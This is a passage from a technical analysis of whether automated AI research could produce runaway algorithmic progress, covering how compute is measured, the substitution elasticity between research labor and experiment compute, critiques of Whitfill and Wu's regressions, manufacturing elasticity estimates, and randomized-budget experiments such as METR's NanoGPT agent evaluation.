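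Kwa's other defense was that the ratio of effective labor to compute changes only 10- to 100-fold in the METR model. In the table of coding labor, the two formulas differ by about 2 percent at 10 times the labor and 10 percent at 100 times. Compute also keeps growing in Kwa's forecasts, usually faster than labor after allowing for diminishing returns to each input. If the inputs were complements, labor would therefore be the bottleneck more often than compute.

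Lifland replied that the ratio does not stay within this range in the AI Futures Model, which allows AI to take over coding completely. He agreed that Cobb-Douglas seems a reasonable approximation in Kwa's model, which approaches full automation without reaching it, so some human work always limits the growth of labor. In the AI Futures Model, the number of AI coders can grow without this limit. Once coding labor has grown a millionfold while experiment compute stays constant, Cobb-Douglas gives more than twice the throughput.

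Over the range that Kwa considers, the elasticity between tasks makes a larger difference than the elasticity between labor and compute. When AI can do 99 percent of coding tasks in abundance, effective coding labor rises 100-fold if tasks cannot substitute for one another, but 1,000-fold at the AI Futures Model's σ of 1/3. With the illustrative parameters, this tenfold difference in labor raises throughput by 37 percent, while switching from CES to Cobb-Douglas at 100 times the labor raises it by 10 percent.

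## Raw compute, algorithm-adjusted compute and the number of frontier-scale experiments

Any index formula still needs a measure of compute. The same chips support more useful experiments if algorithms improve, and fewer if useful experiments have to get bigger. Modelers have used three measures, which grow at very different rates.

### Three measures of the same chips

Raw compute, E, is the amount of computing a lab uses for experiments, adjusted only for the quality of its hardware. Algorithm-adjusted compute, A·E, also accounts for better algorithms. If A doubles, a training run needs half as many operations to reach a given level of performance, so the same chips can run twice as many experiments at that level.

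The number of frontier-scale experiments, N, compares experiment compute with the size of the models a lab is building. Whitfill and Wu define it as

N = x · E/B

where B is the compute of a frontier training run and x, which is at least 1, expresses how far small tests extrapolate. If a lab spends as much compute on research as on its frontier run, it can run one experiment at full scale. If runs a thousandth of that size are just as informative, x is 1,000 and the lab can run 1,000 experiments.

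Cunningham and colleagues list growth figures from which all three measures can be calculated. Algorithmic efficiency triples each year, the stock of AI chips grows 3.3-fold, and the compute of training runs grows four- to fivefold. The table uses 4.5-fold growth for training runs and assumes that x and the share of chips used for experiments stay constant. The last two columns also assume that staff triples each year and use a Cobb-Douglas index with a compute weight of 2/3.

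| Compute input | Growth per year | After five years | Growth of R per year | Implied λ/β |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw compute, E | 3.3-fold | 390-fold | 3.2-fold | 0.95 |
| Algorithm-adjusted compute, A·E | 9.9-fold | 95,000-fold | 6.6-fold | 0.58 |
| Frontier-scale experiments, x·E/B | 0.73-fold | 0.21-fold | 1.2-fold | 6.9 |

The number of frontier-scale experiments falls by about a quarter each year because training runs grow faster than the chip stock. With compute measured this way, research input hardly grows, so the formula implies a lot of progress per unit of input. At a labor weight of 1/3, returns to labor alone are 2.3, which is enough for a runaway, even though compute looks scarcest by this measure. That result depends on the Cobb-Douglas form, and if σ is instead close to zero, as Whitfill and Wu estimate for this measure, extra labor adds almost nothing.

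The decline in N is uncertain. The four- to fivefold annual growth of training runs is an average since 2010. Redwood Research's *What's going on with AI progress and trends?* (2025) instead multiplies 2.6-fold growth in spending by 1.35-fold growth in operations per dollar, which gives 3.5-fold growth a year. At that rate, N falls by only 6 percent a year.

A single lab can depart from the trend for years. OpenAI's N probably rose when it trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5 while its experiment compute kept growing. LessWrong user gw (2026) writes in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining, the initial stage of training, for two years. If larger runs followed in 2026, as gw suggests, N may have fallen again.

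Whitfill and Wu's data can't show such movements. They took the ratio of research compute to training compute from a report that OpenAI spent a third as much on the former as on the latter in 2024, and applied it to every company and year, which makes N constant by assumption. The level of N is also in doubt, because Epoch AI's estimates for the same year, $4.5 billion for experiments and other research and $500 million for final runs, give a ratio of nine.

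The growth of A·E is even more uncertain because it depends on algorithmic efficiency. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess that A grows tenfold per year, with an 80 percent interval from twofold to 50-fold. With 3.3-fold growth in chips, A·E would grow 33-fold per year, with a range of 7-fold to 165-fold across that interval.

These estimates may also be out of date. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) reports that the prediction error of OpenAI's models has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025. But prediction error depends on training compute as well as algorithms. gw attributes the acceleration to both the delayed scale-up and two years of accumulated research, so nobody outside OpenAI can say how much faster A itself has grown.

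### What each measure assumes about experiments

Raw compute is the right input if a test takes a fixed number of operations however good the algorithms are. For example, testing whether a new optimizer stays stable over 10^20 operations requires performing 10^20 operations. Forethought, a research organization that studies the consequences of advanced AI, uses this measure in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, where simulated AI labor grows in proportion to the level of software while compute for experiments stays constant.

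Algorithm-adjusted compute is the right measure if the test model has to reach a certain level of performance. To study how models learn to fix software bugs, for example, a team needs a model that can already program a little. Better algorithms reduce the compute needed to train such a model, so the same chips can support more of these studies.

Counting frontier-scale experiments is the right measure if a test is informative only when it uses a certain fraction of a frontier run's compute. Cunningham and colleagues list as an open question whether the need for experiment compute rises with training compute. Whitfill and Wu mention the related possibility that algorithms which worked well for GPT-2 might be bad for GPT-4. If so, some old findings lose their value as models grow, and a lab has to repeat the tests at the new scale.

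The history since 2012 fits some combinations of measure and elasticity better than others. Greenblatt objected to strong complements because raw compute per researcher has grown too much. With ρ at −0.4 and equal shares in 2012, compute's share would now be only 1.6 percent. Algorithm-adjusted compute makes the problem worse, because an often-cited estimate puts the growth of A between 2012 and 2023 at 22,000-fold, which would lower compute's share to 0.03 percent. Labs would be unlikely to spend billions of dollars on an input that added so little.

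Strong complementarity between research labor and compute is easier to reconcile with the historical record when compute is measured by the number of frontier-scale experiments, N. If N has stayed about constant while effective labor has grown 100-fold, labor's share has fallen from 50 to 14 percent. Compute would then be the scarcer input, but more researchers would still help.

The factor x could change these results. Whitfill and Wu treat it as fixed, but AI researchers might raise it by developing better methods for predicting the results of large runs from small ones. At the growth rates in the table, x would have to rise 36 percent a year to keep N constant.

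### Evidence on small tests

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) trained small language models, with up to 29 million parameters, to measure how the compute saved by each algorithmic improvement depends on scale. An LSTM, the leading type of language model before 2017, needed 7.9 times as much compute as a modern Transformer, the design behind today's models, to reach an easy target for prediction error. It needed 29 times as much to reach a harder target, so the gain from the Transformer grows with scale. Later refinements of the Transformer saved little compute, and the proportion saved was about the same at every scale the researchers tested.

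*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* extrapolates to about 10^22 operations, the 2023 level on the long-run trend for notable models, and accounts for a 3,360-fold gain over the LSTM at that scale. Two scale-dependent changes make up 88 percent of the gain on a logarithmic scale. Switching to the Transformer contributes 352-fold, and replacing the "Kaplan" rule for dividing compute between model size and training data with the later "Chinchilla" rule contributes another 3.7-fold. The abstract of the paper's 2026 conference version gives a total of 6,930-fold, so the extrapolation is sensitive to details.

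These results mean that A has no single value for a modeler to multiply by E. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* compares projected efficiency gains between 2017 and 2025. Efficiency rose 21,400-fold (about 3.5-fold a year) for training runs that grew with the frontier, but only 155-fold (about 1.9-fold a year) for runs that stayed at 10^18 operations. For experiments of constant size, A·E therefore grew about 6-fold a year instead of 11- or 12-fold. Almost all of the 155-fold gain came from the Transformer, so a lab that already used Transformers gained much less.

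The growth of A also depends on the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of ever larger mixture-of-experts models, which are Transformers that use only part of their network for each word. The efficiency of this series grows 63 percent a year relative to LSTMs, but stays constant at twice that of ordinary Transformers. To estimate how many more experiments a lab can run this year, a modeler should compare the lab's algorithms with last year's, because a comparison with LSTMs would include gains the lab made long ago.

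A small test can reveal a gain that grows with scale. At 10^15 operations, which is tiny by current standards, the Transformer already needed only about a sixth of the LSTM's compute to match its performance. Small tests were enough to discover the most important improvement in the study, but not to show how large it would become.

The change from the Kaplan scaling rule to the Chinchilla rule is a better example of a finding that needed scale. According to Forethought, the two rules are about equally efficient at around 10^20 operations and diverge in larger runs. A lab that tested only up to that size would have had no reason to switch. Later work traced the Kaplan rule's errors partly to the small size of the models in the original experiments and partly to other details of those experiments.

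Other examples also suggest that an innovation's benefit depends on scale. Epoch AI cites Alex Paino, who helped train GPT-4.5, as saying that many innovations look good at small scale but not at large scale. Filtering the training data may be one of them, because Forethought describes a study in which it helped small runs and hurt large ones. Reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers shows the opposite pattern, because it rewards a model's successful attempts and so teaches little to a small model that almost never succeeds. The gain from mixture-of-experts models may also depend on scale, although Gundlach and colleagues treat it as a constant factor of two. Forethought cites two studies that found it growing with compute, with estimates of 7-fold at 10^22 operations and 20-fold at 10^20.

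A lab can partly avoid large tests by running small ones at several sizes and extending the trend, as Gundlach and colleagues did for their own estimates, but extending the trend magnifies small errors. Epoch AI points out that the LSTM experiments stayed below 10^17 operations, while the extrapolation goes up to 10^23. If the Transformer's advantage grew a quarter faster or slower with the logarithm of compute than the small runs suggest, its estimated gain at 10^23 operations would change about fivefold. An estimate with that much error is good enough to choose between a Transformer and an LSTM, but not to decide whether to adopt a change that might save 20 percent.

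Gundlach and colleagues conclude that limits on compute could slow both the discovery of better algorithms and the gains from using them. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the second effect with an extreme formula, in which capability equals min(A, B)·B. If B is 10, raising A from 1 to 10 increases capability from 10 to 100, and raising A further has no effect until training runs get larger.

They also offer a less restrictive explanation, which is that labs may have found algorithms that suit large runs because they expected to do such runs. A lab that could not buy more chips would have reason to look for improvements that work at a constant scale, as academic groups with little compute already do. Forethought adds that the past may be a poor guide in either direction, since each increase in scale could make new kinds of improvement possible.

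This evidence supports a measure between the number of frontier-scale experiments and algorithm-adjusted compute. Labs can test most of the small refinements with little compute, so counting only frontier-scale experiments understates what a lab can learn. But multiplying E by the efficiency gains of frontier models overstates it, because efficiency has improved much less for small experiments.

### When better algorithms raise both inputs

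The choice of measure matters most once AI systems do all the research labor. If the unit of labor is the work that one unit of inference compute did at the start, research labor is L = A·K, where K is the inference compute used for research. With algorithm-adjusted experiments, A multiplies the compute input too. For any index F with constant returns to scale, multiplying both inputs by A multiplies the result by A:

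R = F(A·E, A·K) = A · F(E, K)

On a constant stock of chips, E and K don't change, so F(E, K) is a constant. Putting R into the idea-production equation gives

dA/dt = θ · A^φ · [A · F(E, K)]^λ = θ · F(E, K)^λ · A^(φ+λ)

Progress accelerates if φ + λ is greater than 1. This condition doesn't depend on the elasticity of substitution, σ, because σ matters only when one input grows more than the other, and here the ratio of A·E to A·K never changes. The shares of labor and compute also stay constant, so R has no ceiling even if the inputs are perfect complements.

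With φ at 0.4 and λ at 0.8, the sum is 1.2 and progress accelerates, just as it would if labor were the only input. If only labor benefits from better algorithms and σ is below 1, labor's share shrinks toward zero and the sum falls toward 0.4. Someone who believes compute is a severe bottleneck therefore has to argue both that σ is low and that better algorithms do not reduce the compute that experiments need.

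Experiments and AI labor may not gain efficiency at the same rate, because most experiments are training runs, while AI systems that do research run on inference. A faster way of generating text lets a lab run more of these systems but does little for an experiment that tests a new training method. The difference in efficiency gains would narrow if more experiments consisted of running models, for instance to produce training data.

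Suppose efficiency rises 100-fold for AI labor and 10-fold for experiments. With equal weights and ρ at −0.4, R rises 24-fold. It would have risen 100-fold if experiment efficiency had also risen 100-fold, and only 3.9-fold if experiment efficiency had not risen at all. Even a partial gain in experiment efficiency therefore relaxes the bottleneck considerably.

To model a lasting acceleration, each kind of efficiency needs its own idea-production equation. Suppose λ is 0.8 in both equations, while φ is 0.4 for AI labor and only 0.1 for experiments, because ways to reduce the compute an experiment needs run out sooner. Then λ + φ is 1.2 for AI labor and 0.9 for experiments. If the inputs are complements, the slower-growing one eventually determines the growth of R, and progress slows. If they are substitutes, the faster-growing one does, and progress accelerates. The elasticity of substitution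 matters again, but only because one sum is above 1 and the other is below it.

Cunningham and colleagues also separate training efficiency from inference efficiency in an appendix, which leaves out experiment compute for simplicity. They show that gains in inference efficiency can push the whole system into self-sustaining acceleration when gains in training efficiency alone would not. They add that if extra AI labor stopped helping research on training, inference efficiency could keep improving at an accelerating rate while the models' capabilities did not accelerate.

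Algorithmic progress has no such effect on the number of frontier-scale experiments. As Whitfill and Wu note, better algorithms make experiments and frontier training runs more effective in the same proportion, so A cancels out:

x · (A·E)/(A·B) = x · E/B

If the lab's chip stock stays constant, N also stays constant unless x rises or the lab moves chips from final training runs to experiments. The forecast is then the same as with raw compute, although the two measures describe the past very differently.

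A lab could avoid this by keeping the capability of its frontier model constant. If A tripled, it could train an equally capable model with a third of the compute and run three times as many experiments at that smaller scale. N would then grow in proportion to A, as algorithm-adjusted compute does. The lab could do this for a while and then use its more efficient algorithms in a much larger run. But it would have learned little from its experiments about which algorithms work at that larger scale, which is the reason for counting frontier-scale experiments.

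### Counting algorithmic progress twice

Using A·E as an input makes algorithmic efficiency both a cause and a result in the same equation. This is legitimate, since research tools improve research, but the exponent φ already represents the effect of past discoveries on new ones. A modeler who estimates φ with raw compute and then switches to A·E counts part of that effect twice.

The overlap is exact under Cobb-Douglas. Compute enters the idea-production equation as (A·E)^(γλ), which equals A^(γλ)·E^(γλ). Moving the first factor into A^φ gives back the equation with raw compute, so

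φ estimated with raw compute = φ estimated with A·E + γλ

If γ is 2/3 and λ is 0.6, then γλ is 0.4. A modeler who estimates φ at 0.4 using raw compute would estimate it at 0 from the same data using algorithm-adjusted compute, A·E. When AI systems do all the labor on a constant stock of chips, both versions make the same prediction.

| Version | Calculation | Total elasticity |
|---|---|---|
| Raw compute throughout | 0.4 + 0.6 × 1/3 | 0.6 |
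| Algorithm-adjusted compute throughout | 0 + 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Raw compute for the estimate, adjusted compute for the forecast | 0.4 + 0.6 | 1.0 |

The consistent versions predict that progress slows down. Mixing them moves the forecast to the edge of a runaway without any new evidence.

The same mistake can occur with estimates of the returns to research, λ/β. If A grows 3.5-fold a year and the other growth rates are those used earlier, the estimate is 1.08 with raw compute and 0.63 with algorithm-adjusted compute. The condition for a runaway, φ + λ > 1, is equivalent to λ/β > 1, but it applies only to the algorithm-adjusted estimate, so using 1.08 would wrongly predict a runaway.

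If σ differs from 1, a modeler can no longer convert between raw and algorithm-adjusted compute by changing φ. If labor and compute are complements (σ < 1) and the number of chips is constant, R has a ceiling with raw compute but not with adjusted compute, which still grows as A grows. Whitfill and Wu's estimate of σ fell to 0.89 with an alternative price series that came from including A in the compute input, so a modeler who adjusts compute for algorithms can't simply keep a σ estimated without the adjustment.

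Scale-dependent progress creates a further kind of double counting. Epoch AI argues that models of a software-driven runaway count gains from training larger AI models as gains from research effort. In Forethought's comparison, efficiency grows about half as fast at a constant 10^18 operations as at the frontier. If the constant-scale rate is the right one for a lab with a fixed stock of chips, the estimated returns to research are also about half as large. Epoch AI thinks that its higher estimate of software progress partly offsets this, and that a runaway is less likely on balance but still possible.

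### A model of research on constant compute

A 2026 forum model of AI research on constant compute tries to avoid these problems by replacing the static index with an equation for how much each discovery improves the inputs. In the notation used here, the model amounts to

dA/dt = θ · A^φ · (A^a · E)^(γλ) · (A^b · L)^((1−γ)λ)

The exponent a determines how much algorithmic progress increases effective experiment compute, and b how much it increases the effectiveness of AI researchers. L now stands for the number of AI researchers at their starting effectiveness, which is constant if the chips are. Everything except A is then constant, and progress accelerates if

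φ + aγλ + b(1−γ)λ > 1

This condition includes the earlier cases. Setting a to 0 and b to 1 gives the Cobb-Douglas condition with raw compute, and setting both to 1 gives φ + λ > 1. The results below use equal weights, with φ at 0.4 and λ at 0.8.

| a (experiments) | b (AI researchers) | Total exponent on A |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.8 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 1.0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1.2 |
| 0 | 2 | 1.2 |

If AI researchers become smarter as well as cheaper, b can exceed 1, and progress can accelerate even if experiments gain nothing from better algorithms. The model's author considers b the most important unknown, because nobody can measure it yet and other research fields offer no precedent. a is somewhat easier to estimate. For experiments of constant size, Forethought's figures suggest a value of about 0.5 if A measures efficiency at the frontier.

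The model usefully separates effects that a single exponent on A would hide. But it still relies on a static index, because multiplying powers of compute and labor gives a Cobb-Douglas index, which assumes that σ is 1. Its author acknowledges that one could put a CES index inside the equation. If compute and labor were complements in that index and b were greater than a, effective labor would outgrow effective experiment compute, and labor's weight would shrink. In the last row of the table, the total exponent would start at 1.2 and fall toward 0.4.

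The author also expects the total exponent to fall as algorithms approach the limit of what a constant stock of chips can do. The model leaves out new kinds of experiments that more compute might make possible. If the most valuable improvements show up only in larger runs, a lab on constant chips would run out of improvements sooner than the model predicts, whatever the values of a and b.

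## Estimates of the substitution elasticity from data

Whitfill and Wu were the first to estimate the elasticity of substitution from the choices of AI companies, and they got two contradictory results. They found that labor and compute are strong substitutes if the input is raw compute, but close to perfect complements if it is the number of frontier-scale experiments. In September 2026, Cunningham and colleagues, including Whitfill and Wu, called the findings inconclusive and listed no other estimate. A month later, Tadepalli still cited the same work for the possibility that experiment compute strongly complements research labor.

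### Measuring σ from prices

Computing has become much cheaper relative to researchers' pay. If companies responded by using far more compute per researcher, the two inputs are probably easy to substitute. If they barely changed the mix, the inputs are probably complements.

The formal version starts from the cost-minimization condition for a CES index, with 1/σ in place of 1−ρ:

((1−γ)/γ) · (E/L)^(1/σ) = w/p

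where w is the wage and p is the price of a unit of compute. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

ln(E/L) = σ · ln(w/p) + σ · ln(γ/(1−γ))

This is a straight line with slope σ. The last term is constant as long as the compute weight γ does not change. If wages rise tenfold relative to compute prices and compute per researcher rises 30-fold, σ is ln 30 / ln 10, or 1.48. If compute per researcher rises only threefold, σ is 0.48. A regression finds the slope that best fits many such observations.

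Spending leads to the same conclusion. When compute per researcher rises 30-fold and the relative price of compute falls tenfold, spending on compute triples relative to payroll. σ is above 1 if spending shifts toward the input that is getting relatively cheaper, and below 1 if it shifts away from it.

### The data

Whitfill and Wu collected yearly data on DeepMind (2014–2024), OpenAI (2016–2024), Anthropic (2022–2024) and DeepSeek (2023–2024), with one observation per company per year. The main regressions have 27 observations, although these date ranges add up to only 25.

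| Variable | Source | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Labor, L | Headcounts from the data firm PitchBook | Researchers are a constant share of staff, and AI supplied no labor before 2025 |
| Wage, w | Accounts of DeepMind (2014–2023) and OpenAI (2016–2018); otherwise job postings, salary websites and news reports | Salary is a constant 40 percent of total pay |
| Compute price, p | Cloud rents per operation | Each company used the chips that seemed likely for that year |
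| Training compute, B | A public database of notable AI models, added up by company and year | A company with no major release used as much as in the year before |
| Experiment compute, E | One third of training compute | The ratio is the same for every company and year |

Whitfill and Wu call experiment compute their coarsest variable. Their regressions include company fixed effects, which give each company its own constant. Lasting differences between companies in compute per employee therefore don't affect the slope, which depends only on changes within companies over time.

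### Two results

With raw compute, the estimate of σ is 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34, or 0.66 after allowing for guesswork in the data. Using the larger error, the 95 percent interval runs from 1.3 to 3.9. Every value in that interval is above 1, which means labor and compute are substitutes.

The second regression replaces raw compute with the number of frontier-scale experiments, x·E/B. Each of these experiments costs p·B/x, so its price rises when frontier training runs get larger. Putting this quantity and price into the first equation and collecting terms gives

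ln(E/L) = σ · ln(w/p) + (1−σ) · ln B + constant

The factor x, which expresses how far small tests extrapolate, changes only the constant, so Whitfill and Wu added ln B to the regression and again took σ from the coefficient on ln(w/p). The estimate fell to −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18, which rises to 0.42 after allowing for guesswork. σ cannot be negative in this model, but the 95 percent interval, from −0.9 to 0.7, includes zero. If σ is zero, more labor adds nothing without more frontier-scale experiments, while at 0.7 it could still multiply research input several times.

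### Why the two results differ

A hypothetical company with steady growth shows where the contradiction comes from. Each year its training and experiment compute grow 4.5-fold, its staff grows 1.6-fold, and wages rise 1.5-fold relative to the price of a computing operation. Algorithmic efficiency, A, doubles every eight months.

| Change per year | Raw compute | Algorithm-adjusted compute | Frontier-scale experiments |
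|---|---|---|---|
| Wage relative to the price of one unit | 1.5-fold | 4.2-fold | 0.33-fold |
| Units per employee | 2.8-fold | 8.0-fold | 0.63-fold |
| Spending on compute relative to payroll | 1.9-fold | 1.9-fold | 1.9-fold |
| Implied σ | 2.55 | 1.43 | 0.43 |

Spending shifts toward compute by the same amount in every column. Raw compute is getting cheaper, so this shift makes compute and labor look like substitutes. A frontier-scale experiment gets three times as expensive relative to wages each year, because training runs grow faster than the price of an operation falls. When compute is measured in these experiments, the same shift makes the two inputs look like complements.

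The middle column casts doubt on Whitfill and Wu's estimate of 0.89. For that estimate, they adjusted the compute price for better algorithms, but their description mentions no matching change to the quantity of compute. If better algorithms make each operation more useful, both the price and the quantity have to change. In the example, adjusting only the price gives a σ of 0.72, while adjusting both gives 1.43. With steady growth, adjusting both adds the same growth rate to the numerator and the denominator, so it moves a σ of 2.55 closer to 1 but never below it. The estimate of 0.89 is therefore weak evidence that labor and compute are complements.

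### The assumed ratio of experiments to training

Setting E to one third of B in every year is a bigger problem for the second regression than for the first. It holds the number of frontier-scale experiments constant, and in the second regression it also puts training compute, B, on both sides of the equation. Since E is B/3, ln(E/L) equals ln B − ln L minus a constant. With ln B also on the right, only headcount is left to explain. The estimate of −0.10 means that, at a given level of training compute, headcount was 0.10 percent higher when wages were 1 percent higher relative to compute prices. This result uses no independent data on experiments. The regression's R² of 0.98 is also less impressive than it looks, because training compute accounts for much of the variation on both sides.

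Whitfill and Wu see one argument for the frontier-scale version: if the regression with raw compute were correct, adding training compute should not change the coefficient on prices. But random variation in training compute could change that coefficient even if the raw-compute regression is correct. Suppose labor and raw compute are substitutes, with a σ of 2.55. When a company happens to release an unusually large model, both ln(E/L) and ln B are high that year, so the regression gives ln B a spurious positive coefficient. In the example, ln B grows 3.71 times as fast as ln(w/p). A spurious coefficient of 0.71 on ln B would therefore lower the estimate of σ to 2.55 − 0.71 × 3.71, or about −0.1, which is almost exactly what Whitfill and Wu found.

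In the frontier-scale model, the coefficient on ln B must also equal 1−σ, so the same regression gives a second estimate of σ. Whitfill and Wu used only the coefficient on prices. In the example, a coefficient of 0.71 on ln B would imply a σ of 0.29 instead of −0.1. A large gap between the two estimates in the real data would suggest that the model is wrong.

The ratio of one third also conflicts with Epoch AI's estimates for OpenAI in 2024, which imply a ratio of nine, 27 times as high. One commenter calculated that the method used to get the one-third ratio implies OpenAI spent about $30 million on research compute in a year when it actually spent at least $1 billion.

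An error of the same size in every year would only change the constant, but σ would be biased if the ratio of experiment to training compute changed over time. If the true ratio rose 27-fold over ten years, the example's estimates would be 3.4 with raw compute and 0.13 with frontier-scale experiments. If it fell 27-fold, they would be 1.7 and 0.73. The two versions still contradict each other in both cases. They agree, at a σ of 1, only if the ratio fell by 47 percent every year, which would have kept compute's share of spending constant. Both results depend on the assumption that this share rose, so better records of past spending on experiments would be especially valuable.

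### Staff, wages and sample size

Counting all staff instead of only researchers probably matters less. If researchers fell from 80 to 40 percent of the example company's staff over ten years, σ would be 2.7 instead of 2.55 with raw compute, and 0.36 instead of 0.43 with frontier-scale experiments.

Errors in wages could matter more. If equity made total pay grow 10 percent a year faster than salaries, the estimate with raw compute would fall from 2.55 to 2.1. The wage series also switches measures partway through. Company accounts give average pay for all staff, while job postings and salary websites give pay for research scientists at a particular level of seniority, so measured pay may jump when the source changes even if actual pay does not.

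Whitfill and Wu reran the regressions on subsets of the sample and with other methods. The standard errors in brackets account for uncertainty in the estimated data, except in the last row.

| Version | σ with raw compute | σ with frontier-scale experiments | Observations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main result | 2.58 (0.66) | −0.10 (0.42) | 27 |
| From 2020 onward | 1.49 (0.63) | −0.77 (0.57) | 16 |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 (0.45) | −0.13 (0.42) | 23 |
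| DeepMind only | 2.30 (0.81) | −0.01 (0.42) | 11 |
| Different compute price | 0.89 (0.12) | −0.13 (0.16) | 27 |
| Local wages as an instrument | 2.77 (0.31) | 0.13 (0.38) | 27 |

The DeepMind result is reassuring about wages, because the company's accounts cover all but one of its years. With raw compute, the interval for the estimate from 2020 onward runs from 0.25 to 2.7, so it doesn't rule out that labor and compute are complements in the period most relevant to current AI research. Because there are only four companies, standard errors that allow for correlation within each company are unreliable.

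### Prices and technology changing together

Wages and compute per employee can rise for the same reason. If better software tools let each researcher manage more experiments, companies will buy more compute per researcher and may also pay researchers more. In the regression, this would wrongly appear as substitution in response to prices, a problem economists call simultaneity.

To reduce it, Whitfill and Wu used local wages for skilled workers as an instrument, so they relied only on the part of the price ratio that local wages predict. They argue that local wages affect a lab's mix of inputs only by changing the cost of researchers. The results hardly changed. But an AI boom can raise pay across San Francisco while also changing how labs do research, so the argument may fail for OpenAI and Anthropic, which supply about half of the data. The instrument is also much weaker in the frontier-scale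 regression. Its F-statistic, which measures how well it predicts the price ratio, is 125 with raw compute but 9.9 once the regression includes training compute, just below the 10 that economists often treat as the minimum.

A more basic difficulty is that an instrument that rises steadily over time cannot remove the trend in the data. Between 2014 and 2024, AI companies learned that larger models work better, which would have led them to buy more compute per researcher even at constant prices. In the CES formula, this shift would appear as a rise in γ, which the regressions assume is constant. The regressions also have no control for changes over time that affect all companies, so they attribute the whole shift to prices or to training compute.

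Diamond, McFadden and Rodriguez proved in 1978 that a time series of output, inputs and marginal products is not enough to determine σ. *Micro Data and Macro Technology* (Oberfield and Raval, 2021) explains that estimating σ also requires price changes that are unrelated to changes in technology.

### Estimates from American factories

AI modelers take their elasticities mainly from Oberfield and Raval's research on manufacturing. The usual figure of 0.7 comes from a working paper, Oberfield and Raval (2014), which found that the elasticity of substitution between capital and labor in American manufacturing had been stable at about that level since 1970. The published version (2021) gives a range of 0.5 to 0.7 and finds a slight decline, so modelers are using the top of the revised range. With equal weights on the two inputs, lowering σ from 0.7 to 0.5 reduces the maximum increase in combined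 research input from unlimited labor from five- or sixfold to twofold.

Oberfield and Raval used the US Census of Manufactures to compare factories in places with different wages, rather than relying on a trend over time. A factory in a high-wage area has more reason to replace workers with machines. Because productive factories might themselves push up local wages, Oberfield and Raval used instruments based on differences in climate and on the local mix of industries. Individual factories had elasticities between about 0.3 and 0.5, the same range that Raval (2018) reports in *The Micro Elasticity of Substitution and Non-Neutral Technology*.

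Substitution is easier for manufacturing as a whole than for one factory, because customers can switch between factories. When wages rise, products from factories with many workers become relatively expensive, and factories with more machines gain sales. In the simplest version of the model,

σ_total = (1−χ) · σ_factory + χ · ε

where ε measures how strongly customers respond to prices, and χ how much factories differ in their use of capital. If σ_factory is 0.4, ε is 4 and χ is 0.05, σ_total is 0.58. Customers' switching accounts for 0.2 of that, or about a third, which is also its approximate share in Oberfield and Raval's results.

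AI research has no equivalent customers, but managers can move staff and chips between projects that need different amounts of compute. The elasticity for a whole lab could therefore be much higher than for any single project. Oberfield and Raval mention an extreme case from the economist Hendrik Houthakker, in which each producer uses capital and labor in fixed proportions, yet the whole economy behaves as if σ were 1.

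The factory estimates have several limits as a guide to AI research. Davidson points out that a factory has no obvious equivalent of a smaller experiment. Local wages also vary far less than the ratio of labor to compute would if AI systems did all the research. Even within manufacturing, Oberfield and Raval found that the elasticity is substantially higher in less-developed countries.

Oberfield and Raval's analysis of technological change offers some support for a higher long-run value. They show that if producers can develop new methods in response to prices, the elasticity lies between their main estimate and 1. This fits Davidson's argument that research organizations would adapt to abundant labor, but it gives no reason to expect strong substitutes. Oberfield and Raval also list estimates by other economists that range from 0.5 to 1.6. Even for capital and labor, which economists have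 studied for decades, whether the inputs appear to be complements or substitutes can depend on the estimation method.

### Randomized budgets

Cunningham and colleagues propose that labs give teams randomized amounts of labor and experiment compute. Random assignment would solve the simultaneity problem, because neither wages nor new technology would determine which teams got more compute. Labs would also measure progress directly, so the estimate would not require assuming that they minimize costs.

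The size of the change in budgets is critical. The table shows how much research input rises when compute is held constant and the two inputs start with equal weights.

| σ | Twice the labor | 10 times the labor | 100 times the labor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.33-fold | 1.8-fold | 2.0-fold |
| 0.71 | 1.38-fold | 2.4-fold | 3.9-fold |
| 1 | 1.41-fold | 3.2-fold | 10-fold |
| 2.58 | 1.47-fold | 4.6-fold | 35-fold |

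Doubling labor gives similar results at every σ. Suppose progress is proportional to research input, and the progress of teams with identical budgets typically differs from the average by a factor of two. If a lab compared teams at two labor levels, one double the other, it would need more than 13,000 teams at each level to have an 80 percent chance of distinguishing a σ of 0.71 from a σ of 1. With a tenfold difference in labor, it would need about 120 teams at each level. No lab can spare even that many human teams, and a tenfold larger team would also need new managers and time to organize itself.

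Cunningham and colleagues suggest experimenting with AI labor instead of human labor, which would be cheaper. An experimenter can run the same agent hundreds of times, each time setting separate random limits on its inference spending and experiment compute. The results would apply to AI researchers, whose elasticity may differ from that of people, but AI researchers are the relevant labor in most scenarios of automated research.

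An evaluation by METR (2026) shows what such an experiment could look like. METR had AI agents work on the NanoGPT speedrun, in which participants train a small language model to a fixed level of performance as fast as possible. The starting record was under 90 seconds, so agents could test ideas quickly. METR compared the agents' progress per dollar with that of human contributors, who needed roughly $2,500 of labor for each 1 percent improvement. The best agents were more cost-effective than people only up to a budget of about $3,000.

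Experiments made up about 70 to 90 percent of the cost of most runs. This share is not an estimate of γ, because the agents had continuous access to four H100 servers and probably ran many wasteful experiments. METR also did not vary labor and compute separately, so the results cannot determine σ.

The evaluation does point to two difficulties. The apparent gains of two older models, GPT-5 and Opus 4.1, disappeared when METR retested their final programs, so an experimenter must set aside compute for repeat tests. METR also expects agents to run out of the kinds of improvement they can find. Extra AI labor would then add little, which could look like a shortage of compute. An experimenter could tell which is the cause by giving some agents more compute as well. If that doesn't help either, the agents have probably run out of improvements they can find.

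NanoGPT is also far smaller than any frontier model. Some discoveries carry over to larger models. For example, contributors invented the training method Muon for NanoGPT, and developers have since adopted it widely. But an experiment at this scale cannot show how often a promising idea fails in a large training run.

### Asking managers

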